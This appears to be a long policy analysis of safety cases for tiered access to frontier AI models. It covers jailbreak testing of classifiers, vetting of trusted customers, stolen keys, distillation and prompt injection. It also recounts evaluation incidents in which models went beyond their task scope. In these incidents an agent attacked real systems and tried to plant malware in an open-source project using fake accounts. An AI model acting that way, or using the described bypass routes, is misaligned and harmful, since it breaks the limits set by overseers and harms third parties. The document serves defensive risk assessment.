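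The example safety case covers one assistant with one set of safeguards, but it supports the tier-by-tier view. One of its claims is that the safeguards tested are no stronger than those in use. A test of Fable's classifiers would not meet that condition for Mythos, because Mythos's cyber classifiers are looser.

In the same formula, E(r) is close to zero for requests that a trusted tier permits, so a malicious user in that tier does about as well as with the unprotected model. The developer can still keep the risk low by making N small, which it tries to do through vetting. The second red team's method would also apply, with testers measuring how much time and money it takes to get approved.

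Some of the other inputs would have to change. A rogue employee of a security firm isn't a novice and could do a lot of harm without AI. The one-month allowance would also be hard to defend in cybersecurity, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into the Zero Energy network in about 15 hours. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month is too slow if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. That gap directly affects most of the trusted tiers on sale, which are for cybersecurity.

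### How Anthropic argued for its trusted users in 2025

Anthropic has already made a short argument of this kind. The trusted-user rule in its May 2025 policy let it reduce safeguards if it showed that other controls provided "equivalent levels of assurance".

In its safeguards report that month, Anthropic said it vetted these users by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with company policies and how well it protected its information. According to the report, someone planning a chemical or biological weapon could exploit an exemption by winning approval as a trusted customer or by taking over a real one's access, for instance by stealing the key its software uses to reach the model. Anthropic judged both unlikely because of its vetting, its monitoring of trusted customers' usage, its searches for leaked keys and the security it required of customers.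 It also paid outside firms to look for markets in stolen keys, especially those of exempt organisations.

These are sensible controls, but the published argument for them is one paragraph long and has no figures. Anthropic doesn't disclose how many organisations had exemptions, how many it had turned down, or whether anyone had tried to fool the reviewers. For the public tier, it published detailed red-teaming results and an estimate of how often a serious jailbreak would be available. Readers therefore can't tell whether the two tiers had equivalent levels of assurance.

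Anthropic argued that nobody could yet quantify the risk of AI-assisted weapons from solid real-world statistics, so it interpreted its standard qualitatively, as a duty to put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm. That approach is honest about the uncertainty, but it makes it hard to add up the risks from different routes, because two routes that are each "unlikely" may or may not be acceptable together.

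The 2025 report had stricter requirements for new tiers than Anthropic's current policy. Before the company offered a significantly new form of access that might make safeguards harder to enforce, its Responsible Scaling Officer had to reconsider the threats, the access controls and the consistency of safeguards across products. Evidence of a meaningful change, such as a series of leaked credentials, required an investigation and corrective action within 30 days.

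### A worked example with two tiers

The following example is hypothetical, and all its numbers are invented. It shows how separate arguments could combine, and where they could go wrong.

Ten capable attackers use the public tier in a given year, and each has a 2% chance of getting past the safeguards and obtaining seriously dangerous help. The expected number of successes is

10 × 0.02 = 0.2.

The trusted tier has 5,000 users. One in 100,000 is malicious, and nothing stops that person from getting the same help. This adds

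5,000 × 0.00001 = 0.05.

The total is 0.25. If the developer has set a limit of 0.3 expected successes a year, the model passes.

So far each attacker has stayed in one tier. Suppose that each of the ten also has a chance q of obtaining trusted access, whether by deceiving the reviewers, stealing a key or bribing an employee. An attacker now fails only if both routes fail, so the total becomes

10 × [1 − 0.98 × (1 − q)] + 0.05.

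With q at 3%, this is about 0.54, and the model fails by a wide margin. The total reaches the limit when q is about 0.5%.

Better filters on the public tier can't fix this. Even if they stopped every attack, a 3% chance of trusted access would still contribute 0.3, and the malicious users already in the trusted tier would bring the total to 0.35. The developer would have to improve its vetting and account security, or limit what trusted users can do.

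The example also shows the problem with ignoring the differences between tiers. If the developer treated every tier as having no safeguards, it would count all ten attackers as successful, and the total would be about 10, more than 30 times the limit. It would then have to withdraw a product that meets its standard with q below 0.5%. If it instead assumed that Fable's filters protected everybody, it would underestimate the total by leaving out the trusted tier's contribution.

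### Cases that pass separately and fail together

Suppose the developer had written two safety cases and compared each with the limit of 0.3. The public case would pass at 0.2 and the trusted case at 0.05. Neither author would have had reason to include q, since the attacker is first a problem for the public tier and later for the trusted tier. Three tiers at 0.2 each would also pass individually, but their total of 0.6 would be twice the limit.

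Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, raise a related objection to a proposal for separate AI safety cases for stages such as pretraining. They say that splitting the argument undermines a safety case's main strength, which is that it allows holistic evaluation of the system. They are writing about development stages, but the objection applies at least as well to tiers, since attackers can choose between tiers and will look for the weakest.

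Safety engineers have long dealt with this by assessing both the parts and the total. The UK Ministry of Defence (2019) told project teams to set their criteria for tolerable risk so that they could assess the combined risk of the whole system. In its guidance on estimating risk, the ministry asks what risk accidents pose "individually and in total", and its procedure for accepting risk applies to both. Military aviation calls the total "aggregated risk", a term the UK government's *RA1210 Issue 9* takes from an international standard. When parts of a system have their own safety cases, the ministry expects the project to reconcile them with the case for the whole, partly to catch problems where the parts meet.

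For an AI model, this would mean one overall case with a fixed limit and a share of that limit for each tier. In the worked example, the developer might allot 0.2 to the public tier and 0.1 to the trusted tier, and split the trusted tier's share equally between malicious customers and intruders. The trusted branch would then have to guarantee that a capable attacker has at most a 0.5% chance of getting in, and the public branch could rely on that guarantee. Habli and Kelly use argument contracts for this purpose. A new tier would need a share of the same 0.3, so the developer would have to take it from an existing tier's share or reduce the risk somewhere else.

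Dividing a limit like this requires numbers, and Anthropic has said that it can't estimate them confidently. A developer could at least do it qualitatively, by listing the routes that cross from one tier to another and naming the person responsible for each. This would ensure that someone is responsible for a route such as q, though it wouldn't prove that the total is acceptable.

Tiers can also make each other safer. In its 2025 report, Anthropic argued that people have less incentive to search for jailbreaks when those with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption. If that is right, closing the trusted tier would remove that tier's own risk but increase the risk of jailbreaks in the public tier, because some frustrated researchers would start attacking the public filters and might publish what they found. A safety case that covered only the public tier would treat this benefit as fixed,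 when it depends on the developer continuing to run the trusted tier.

### What vetting can show

The trusted branch is only as strong as the evidence that the share of malicious customers and the chance of an outsider getting in are small. Both are very hard to measure.

If the developer monitored 5,000 vetted users for a year and found no abuse, that would not be enough to support the assumption that one user in 100,000 is malicious. It would rule out only rates above about one in 1,700, at 95% confidence. The next 5,000 users approved in the same way could still include three malicious ones, 60 times the 0.05 expected at the assumed rate. To support that rate directly, the developer would need a clean record from about 300,000 users and monitoring that caught every case of abuse.

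The chance of getting in is easier to test, because the developer can hire people to try. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes testing a safety case by picking an assumption it depends on and searching for examples where that assumption fails. It also suggests giving testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might invest. The same approach would work for vetting. Testers could apply with invented companies and borrowed credentials, and the developer would count how many applications its reviewers approved.

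A developer could show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of such applications succeed only if its reviewers rejected about 600 in a row. Convincing applications are expensive to produce, so few developers would test that many. Testers also can't legally bribe an employee or steal a passport. Clymer and colleagues face the same problem when they test identity checks, and use expert judgement to account for the illegal methods. A smaller test would still be worth running. If testers got two fake firms approved in 30 attempts, the developer would know that its trusted branch had failed.

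Banks have decades of experience with this kind of checking. In the United States they must form a reasonable belief that they know each customer's true identity, and they investigate higher-risk customers more closely, for example by finding out who really owns a company. They also watch for sudden changes in how a customer uses an account. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends similar checks for AI, along with a statement of intended use that the developer can compare with the customer's later requests. But customers can evade such controls. When the law required banks to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers split larger sums across days and accounts, until the government made that a crime. A malicious AI customer could likewise spread a project across several approved accounts, and the heaviest penalty a developer can impose alone is to close them.

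Customers hold part of the evidence. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders better access than attackers, would reserve minimal safeguards for organisations such as the makers of major operating systems, partly because their strong security makes it harder for an attacker to steal their credentials. The developer's safety case would then depend on defences that its customers run. These organisations are also high-value targets for hostile states, so the accounts with the most dangerous access would be among the most heavily attacked.

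Conditions of use have a similar weakness. When a military project goes ahead with limits on how people may use the equipment, the UK Ministry of Defence expects the project team to consider how to enforce those limits and whether they could create new hazards. Anthropic requires attestations for Red Team Access and has grounds to end access if they turn out to be false, but they are weak evidence that the promised device and network restrictions are in place. An inspection or an automated check of the device would be much better evidence.

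Sometimes the developer doesn't choose the customers. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, at the government's request, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Companies have also sought places in a government "trusted partner" programme that offers access to advanced models before public release, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports widespread confusion about it. Government vetting could be better than OpenAI's, because a government may know things about an applicant that no company could find out. But a developer that can't see how officials reached their decisions can't estimate the share of malicious customers or test the reviewers with fake applications, so its safety case for that tier would have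 to assume that the government's judgement is sound.

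## Whether the public tier's safeguards withstand attack

Someone who can jailbreak the public tier doesn't need to deceive a reviewer or steal a trusted customer's key. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so a user who got past all of Fable's extra safeguards would in effect be using Mythos without any vetting. The dispute between the three views therefore depends largely on how well those safeguards hold.

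In the earlier notation, the public tier lies between two limits for dangerous work:

C(fallback) ≤ C(public) ≤ C(k₀),

where C(fallback) is the most harmful thing a user could get done with the older model that answers blocked requests, and C(k₀) is the limit with every safeguard off. While the safeguards hold, the public tier stays near the lower limit, and the developer can argue for it separately. A universal jailbreak would move it towards the upper limit.

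### How Fable screens a request

Fable 5.1 screens cybersecurity requests in two stages, according to Anthropic's system card. A probe, which is a detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic and escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A classifier, itself a language model, then reads the escalated traffic, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block it. Anthropic trained the classifier on forbidden exchanges and on attacks generated by its automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts on its own, because those make widespread abuse possible.

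Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8, because blocked cyber requests mostly go to that older model. But a user who evades the classifiers could get as much help as Mythos 5.1 would give.

A safety case that claims "no worse than Opus 4.8" also needs a sound case for Opus 4.8 itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. One group, which Anthropic connects with Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations. The Opus models involved weren't necessarily Opus 4.8.

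Fable's classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin, which the company made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests within this margin, so it yields something the developer would have been fairly comfortable allowing. A narrow harmful jailbreak elicits one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one elicits a whole class of them. At the end of June, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 to be minor.

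### What attackers have managed

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty that invited outsiders to look for jailbreaks. They found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Another outside partner tried single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests. However, Anthropic acknowledged that the AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic's robustness results for Fable 5.1 include no follow-up to that testing.

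A thousand hours sounds like a lot, but a thousand customers trying for an hour each would match it on launch day. Suppose that universal jailbreaks turn up at a steady rate of λ per hour of skilled effort. The chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is then

e^(−1000λ),

which drops below 5% only when λ is more than about 0.003. The bounty therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above one jailbreak per 330 hours or so. At that rate, outsiders who put in 10,000 hours would find about 30. The true rate could be far lower, but the bounty alone can't show it.

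Anthropic's stated goal for Fable is to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that Anthropic can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. It doesn't claim that Fable is unbreakable. A safety case built on that goal needs evidence about detection as well as how rarely testers succeed at jailbreaking it.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost to reliably jailbreak four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI attacked all four under identical conditions. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and a universal jailbreak for either would cost at least an estimated $14,000. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimated costs differed by more than a hundredfold across the four models.

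FAR.AI's result is more convincing than the bounty because an outside group ran the same test on competing products. But the attacker in Clymer and colleagues' example safety case has up to $30,000, about twice the amount the result covers. The result also applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, not the newer, more capable Astra models. A jailbreak of Astra would help an attacker more, so the same resistance would leave more risk.

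Anthropic reported one internal and three external attack tests for Fable 5.1, all for cyber misuse. In the internal test, the attacker is a helpful-only model that simulates a human red-teamer. It can call Fable up to 400 times, gets feedback on which attempts the safeguards blocked, and can return to an earlier point and try again. Each task takes place in an isolated environment and has a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files. A program checks whether the attacker achieved the goal.

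Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 over eight runs per model. Anthropic had said in June that most of the tasks in this test were simple, and that it had seen no successful jailbreak on more realistic ones. The test is good for comparing versions because Anthropic reran the older models whenever it changed the tasks. It is much weaker evidence of how well the safeguards would withstand a patient team of human attackers.

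A human team from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. Each task required a working exploit for a publicly documented vulnerability. The team got no complete exploit from Fable alone and found no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts, some of them automated, and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.

Gray Swan used an automated attacker trained partly on real jailbreaks. The attacker made 100 harmful requests for information and 100 dual-use ones, and got useful answers to two of the dual-use requests and none of the harmful ones. In 24 further scenarios built around known vulnerabilities, it got Fable to identify flaws and sometimes demonstrate them, both of which Anthropic permits, but never to produce a working exploit.

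These results are all good for Fable, but they come from small efforts. Trajectory Labs' 74 hours is less than two working weeks for one person, and an intelligence service could spend that many hours in a day. None of the tests measures how much extra time an attacker must spend for each additional answer. Clymer and colleagues' method needs that figure, so the results can't yet be turned into an estimate of annual harm.

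Evidence from actual use is encouraging but limited. In its misuse report, Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos-class models apart from one case of illicit distillation. But Fable had been on sale for only about nine weeks of the period the report covers, and the report includes only misuse that Anthropic detected. Attackers who can get what they want from an Opus model also have little reason to try to get past Fable's classifiers.

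### When permitted answers add up to an exploit

Anthropic contracts outside firms to attack its safeguards, which gives it some influence over those firms. Payment alone is a weak reason to doubt their results, because red teams build their reputations by breaking safeguards. A more serious problem is that Anthropic decides which findings count as breaks.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded in the system card that all 11 involved only help that its policy allows. In one, Fable found and patched the vulnerability. In the other ten, it answered requests that were individually defensive or educational. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers obtained a working exploit after a less capable model supplied the critical steps.

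Every answer from Fable complied with the policy, yet the testers had an exploit at the end. A safety case limited to Fable would count these sessions as successes for the safeguards. To judge the risk, an author needs to know how much Fable added. If w is the weaker model, Fable's contribution is

C(Fable with w) − C(w alone).

Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well unaided, which would make the difference close to zero. This is plausible for the tasks it used, because the vulnerabilities were public and one was Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021. A control would test this expectation by giving the same people the weaker model alone for the same number of hours. The difference might be larger for a new vulnerability, because the weaker model would have no published exploit to draw on.

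A safety case for a single model doesn't capture well the risk that an attacker will combine it with another model. Anthropic could look for related requests in the traffic it stores from its own models, but if the attacker runs the second model on a private computer, Anthropic has at most the requests sent to its own. A developer could partly address this by giving its red team a strong open-weight model and assessing what the two models achieve together.

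### Grading a jailbreak

Headlines such as Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) could refer to either a bypass that yields routine code or one that opens up the whole model. The difference mattered in June, when a report by Amazon researchers led to the temporary withdrawal of Fable 5. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration.

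After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft framework that scores jailbreaks on four axes. It is working on the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or much faster work by experts |
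| Breadth | How many distinct tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The effort needed to turn a known jailbreak into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public |

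The scores add up to a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic may raise the level, for instance if it has no quick fix or if combining the jailbreak with another makes it worse, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational. Amazon's finding would presumably be rated at or near that level.

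Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been severe, while the same output today scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Scoring jailbreaks this way is sensible for deciding what to fix first. In a safety case, however, a severity rating needs a date, and it can fall because rival models have improved even though Fable is no harder to break.

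The sum also reflects the risk from some attackers better than others. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work scores zero on discoverability, which makes sense if the worry is thousands of criminals copying it. But that difficulty offers no protection against a hostile state that has already done the work. Anthropic can correct for this by raising the level, but only if it learns about the jailbreak.

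Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That statement would still be true if somebody had found a jailbreak one level down, at High, so a safety case should list what testers found at every severity level. It should also list findings like the four assisted exploits from Trajectory Labs, which may get no severity score because Anthropic doesn't regard the answers behind them as violations.

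### Safeguards that change after launch

Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards at least four times between the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and the release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The first change came within two days, when Anthropic replaced the safeguard on requests for help with developing frontier language models. The new safeguard sends such requests to an Opus model, as Fable's other safeguards do. When Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June to reflect this change, it also had to correct passages about alignment and the model's welfare that referred to the old safeguard. A change to one safeguard can therefore affect parts of a safety case that have little to do with misuse by customers.

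The second change was a response to Amazon's report. Anthropic trained a new cyber classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms in ordinary coding. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through at least once in 69 tries, but Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, found both versions extraordinarily strong.

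After Anthropic let every Fable user search source code for vulnerabilities, much of what had counted as a bypass in June became permitted use. Anyone comparing an old red-team score with a new one would therefore first need to recount the old score under the new policy.

The August change to the biology safeguards needs more testing than either of the June changes because it loosened the safeguards. At launch, Anthropic sent almost all biology questions to the fallback model. It then rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate allowed content from restricted content, with advice from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

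That check concerns coverage, meaning whether the classifier fires on restricted content. The announcement includes no results on robustness, meaning whether the classifier still fires when somebody is trying to evade it. Robustness could easily have fallen, because a request about a weapon now only has to pass as permitted biology, whereas it had to pass as something other than biology when nearly all biology was off-limits. The change also made the safety margin thinner, so a minor jailbreak gets closer to dangerous material. But Anthropic says the retrained classifier is better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, and a better classifier can allow more without becoming easier to fool. Determining which effect is larger would require testing the classifier against new attacks.

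FAR.AI found that Fable 5 resisted biological misuse, but the results came out on 29 July, nine days before Anthropic announced the new classifier. They therefore apply to a configuration the public no longer has and can't settle whether the current safeguards withstand attack. The fallback for blocked biology questions also changed, from Opus 4.8 in June to Opus 5 by August, so C(fallback) for biology probably rose even for users whose requests the classifier caught.

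Fable 5.1 then introduced new weights, and its refusals were somewhat weaker. Without a system prompt or the production classifiers, it gave harmless responses to 94.7% of harmful single-message requests across 16 policy areas, compared with 96.9% for Fable 5. The system prompt in Anthropic's own chat application raised Fable 5.1's figure to 99.5%. A business that uses Fable through the API without a comparable prompt therefore relies more on the classifiers, and a red team that tested only the chat application would miss this.

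Repeating every test after every change would be wasteful. Clymer and colleagues' condition that the tested safeguards be no stronger than those in use suggests how much to retest. If the developer tightens the safeguards, most old results still apply, and it mainly has to replay known jailbreaks to check that retraining hasn't reopened one. If it loosens them, the old results no longer cover the newly allowed requests or similar ones, so it needs fresh attacks there, by both people and automated attackers. An exercise the size of Trajectory Labs' would be affordable for each change as large as the one in August.

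A new model needs the full set of tests, even if the developer keeps the same policy. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November with better coding and reasoning, so a jailbreak that is just as hard to find would now give an attacker more help. New weights can also affect the first stage of screening, a probe that reads patterns of activity inside one particular model. If those patterns change, a probe that worked on Fable 5.1 may miss the same request in Fable 5.2 unless Anthropic retrains and tests it.

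## How access leaks between tiers, and configurations left out of the assessment

An attacker who can't get past Fable's classifiers can look for access that doesn't go through them. Vetted customers have such access, and so do many people who aren't customers. The largest failures Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved contractors, outside testers and its own staff. These people used permissive configurations that nobody could buy, so a safety case organised by customer tier would have left those configurations out.

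### How a permissive tier reaches the wrong people

Attackers have already stolen customers' credentials, and a thief with a vetted customer's key gets the access that customer was vetted for. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes attackers using compromised accounts and API keys to target the systems, data and employees of the customers who owned them. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time, so a customer with no data retention would lose that protection. The blog doesn't give the number of cases or mention whether any of the keys were exempt from the classifiers.

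There is much less evidence of sharing and resale. An approved tester who lends a login to a colleague produces much the same traffic as before, so Anthropic could easily miss it. Neither ai.rud.is nor The Next Web describes a case of sharing or resale among the incidents in the August report. The disclosed incidents also neither establish nor rule out that someone has sold access to Mythos or got in through a partner in Project Glasswing. Anthropic used that programme to share Mythos Preview to help secure critical software while holding the model back from general release.

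A malicious employee at a vetted customer wouldn't need to steal or buy access. Neither of the two accounts includes such a case at a customer, but contractors at Anthropic's suppliers did something similar in spring 2026.

A product built on a permissive tier gives its users any abilities its maker fails to block. Anthropic limits this by refusing applications for products that let outsiders prompt the model, but an outsider can sometimes steer an agent without an account. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file, and an agent that reads it carries them out. The August report considers a case where an attacker hijacks an agent with classifier exemptions and broad internet access for work on biological weapons. Anthropic rates serious help by this route as extremely unlikely, mainly because criminals would already profit from hijacking agents to get free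 computing, yet no large operation of that kind is known to have succeeded.

This argument is decent for large-scale hijacking but weaker for an attacker who wants one exploit and needs to hijack only one agent once. It also applies poorly to cybersecurity, where a customer with Red Team Access may have its agents reading malware and probing hostile servers all day. Those agents process far more attacker-controlled material than a biologist's agent would.

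A customer can also copy a tier's abilities by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. The new model has none of the developer's classifiers and keeps working after the developer closes the customer's account. Anthropic has reported one case of distillation on its Fable and Mythos-class models. According to ai.rud.is, the company counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and the new model improves on coding, cyber-offence or biology tests.

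Anthropic's defences hide some of the text that someone copying its model would want to train on. Anthropic summarises the model's thinking and uses Haiku 4.5 to paraphrase passages of 50 to 500 tokens that the model writes between tool calls. To test these defences, Anthropic fine-tuned base models on production transcripts. The defences clearly reduced the gains on coding and cyber tests, but the biology results were mixed. As of mid-July, only Fable 5 had all of these defences, and Anthropic said they were not yet highly robust against deliberate bypass.

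Trusted tiers look more exposed to copying than the public tier, because their customers can legitimately ask for the outputs a copier would value most. A firm with 75 approved users who each ran ten sessions a day would produce 10,000 transcripts in about 13 working days, so volume alone wouldn't reveal that it was copying the model. Anthropic's definition of a distillation attack, quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), refers to people who circumvent controls such as regional restrictions. That definition is a poor fit for a vetted customer that quietly trained a model on its own permitted outputs, because the customer would break the rules without circumventing any controls.

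### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had been using its models for things other than their assigned work. They worked for data-labelling vendors, which hire people to write and rate answers for training. The contractors had obtained an API key by exploiting a flaw in a data-collection platform. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview running without its blocking biological classifiers.

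Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors reached no customer data and didn't breach the company's core networks. The quick response is to Anthropic's credit, but how long an intruder has access depends mostly on how soon somebody notices, and in this case an outsider noticed after two weeks.

Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. Mowshowitz agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have worked on biological weapons, and would worry far more about distillation.

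The access ran through the vendors' environment, separately from the production API that customers use, so Project Glasswing's vetting did not apply. Even if a safety case had described every Glasswing partner correctly, with good evidence that none was malicious or had lost a key, people would still have been using Mythos Preview without Anthropic's approval.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

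A larger failure on the same kind of platform did not involve theft. Anthropic first deployed models protected by its blocking biological classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms, where people talk to models and Anthropic can use their reactions in training. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

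The cause was a single flag that turned off blocking. Anthropic had meant it only for internal use, where some staff need a model without blocking, but it was also set on traffic from the feedback platforms. The flag also turned off logging of what the classifiers would have caught, so reviewers saw no flagged conversations, which is also what they would have seen if nobody had asked anything dangerous.

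Vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted these workers. Anthropic admits that many vendors lacked screening that could stop even people at its lower danger level, CB-1, who have only basic technical training. Most of the workers could hold open-ended conversations instead of just rating fixed answers. In a footnote, Anthropic adds that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. For biology, the platforms therefore amounted to a trusted tier of 50,000 users, with no data on flagged requests and no control by Anthropic over who was admitted.

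After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message a person had sent in the affected period and flag harmful biological content.

| Step | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams on the same infrastructure | 757 |
| From deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 |
| From anyone else | 62 |
| Read by staff | All 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random |

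Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic concludes that the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. Most of the conversations were short, and the company believes a weapons project would need sustained help over weeks.

The review covered every message, but staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. This was a weakness because Anthropic itself names red-teaming as a way to gain access, and the job would have given a malicious person a good excuse for asking about pathogens. Even if all 30 were harmless, up to about 34 of the 378 could have been misuse, at 95% confidence. Reading the other 348 would have taken a small team a few days.

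The argument from short conversations is also limited, because the platforms averaged about 2,660 exchanges per worker and somebody could have spread a long project over many brief chats. To stop this, Sonnet 5 would have had to recognise the separate pieces as harmful, and a patient person would have worded each one to look innocent. There is no evidence here that anyone did so, but the possibility makes the length of a typical conversation the wrong measure. A review of each worker's whole history would be more convincing.

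Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report while the gap was open. It called the report "a risk assessment of Anthropic's activities as a whole". The report included models that Anthropic ran only internally and listed every Claude model in an appendix. It described real-time classifiers and manual vetting of users with exemptions, and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August, Anthropic acknowledged that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and revised the report's risk rating to low.

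Anthropic thinks the gap did almost no harm, but it seems to have made the revision because, as it remarked, the discovery makes other, similar problems more likely. The company had been wrong about who could use its models without safeguards, so it could no longer be as confident in its other beliefs about who had such access. Mowshowitz thinks this is the right thing to worry about. He adds that if somebody told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had avoided the classifiers entirely, without any jailbreak.

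The February report's list of models was apparently complete, but that didn't help because the report left out a way of serving models already on the list. Each main section covered one category of risk and named the models relevant to it. This structure didn't require a list of the ways people could reach those models, so this kind of omission was easy to make. The omission is some of the best evidence for assessing configurations, whether or not each customer tier should have its own argument.

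### Tests that acted on real systems

Tests with the safeguards off are another permissive configuration, and models in such tests have attacked real organisations more than once, including in the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

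In all three cases the model was running without cyber safeguards in an environment that an outside partner had set up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the testers had told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One fictional target shared its name with a real website. The models could reach the internet without breaking out of anything, and they probably had some reason to doubt that the systems they found were real. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Casar (2026) quotes the company's account of Mythos 5 recognising that publishing a software package would be a real attack if the environment were real. The model then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.

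The AI Security Institute had a different kind of incident in late July, because it had deliberately given the models internet access. It ran one challenge 122 times on several models, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets without authorisation. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malware in an open-source project. It picked the wrong project, registered accounts over Tor (a network that hides a user's location), hid the malicious code inside a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to fake approval of the change.

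The users in all of these cases were authorised testers doing what they had agreed to do, so better vetting wouldn't have helped. A safety case for a permissive tier usually covers whether a malicious person could gain access. These incidents show that it also has to cover what the model does when an honest user gives it a difficult goal and an internet connection.

This also applies to paying customers. Anthropic says Mythos 5 "likewise runs without cyber safeguards" for its partners, and at the end of August the company was still writing operating rules for them. A penetration tester's agent has a target, a network connection and a strong push to find a way in, much like the models in the evaluations. The customer's contract may limit the work to its own systems, but the agent also has to recognise where those systems end.

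Anthropic has told Congress that its production safeguards would have prevented the behaviour in the three July incidents. This is plausible because the public classifiers block exploit writing, and if it is true, the incidents are weak evidence against Fable. Casar objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the claim while the company withholds the logs. A safety case author who relies on the claim could test it fairly easily by replaying the same tasks in a sealed copy of the environment with Fable's classifiers on.

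The company now asks outside organisations that test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- The test runs by default in an isolated environment with no connection except to the model's API, and testers confirm this before every evaluation.
- Testers first have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision, and check that the task can actually be solved, because agents facing an impossible task look for other routes.
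- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed. It gives boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and avoids claims about the environment that could turn out to be false.
- A monitor follows the model's thinking, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model leaves the agreed scope.

These practices would probably have prevented the July incidents, where checking the network connection would have been enough. The institute's test is harder to cover because some evaluations need internet access. For those, Anthropic plans to work out with the testers whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. Anthropic's earlier security drive had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Before the incidents, it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts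 afterwards.

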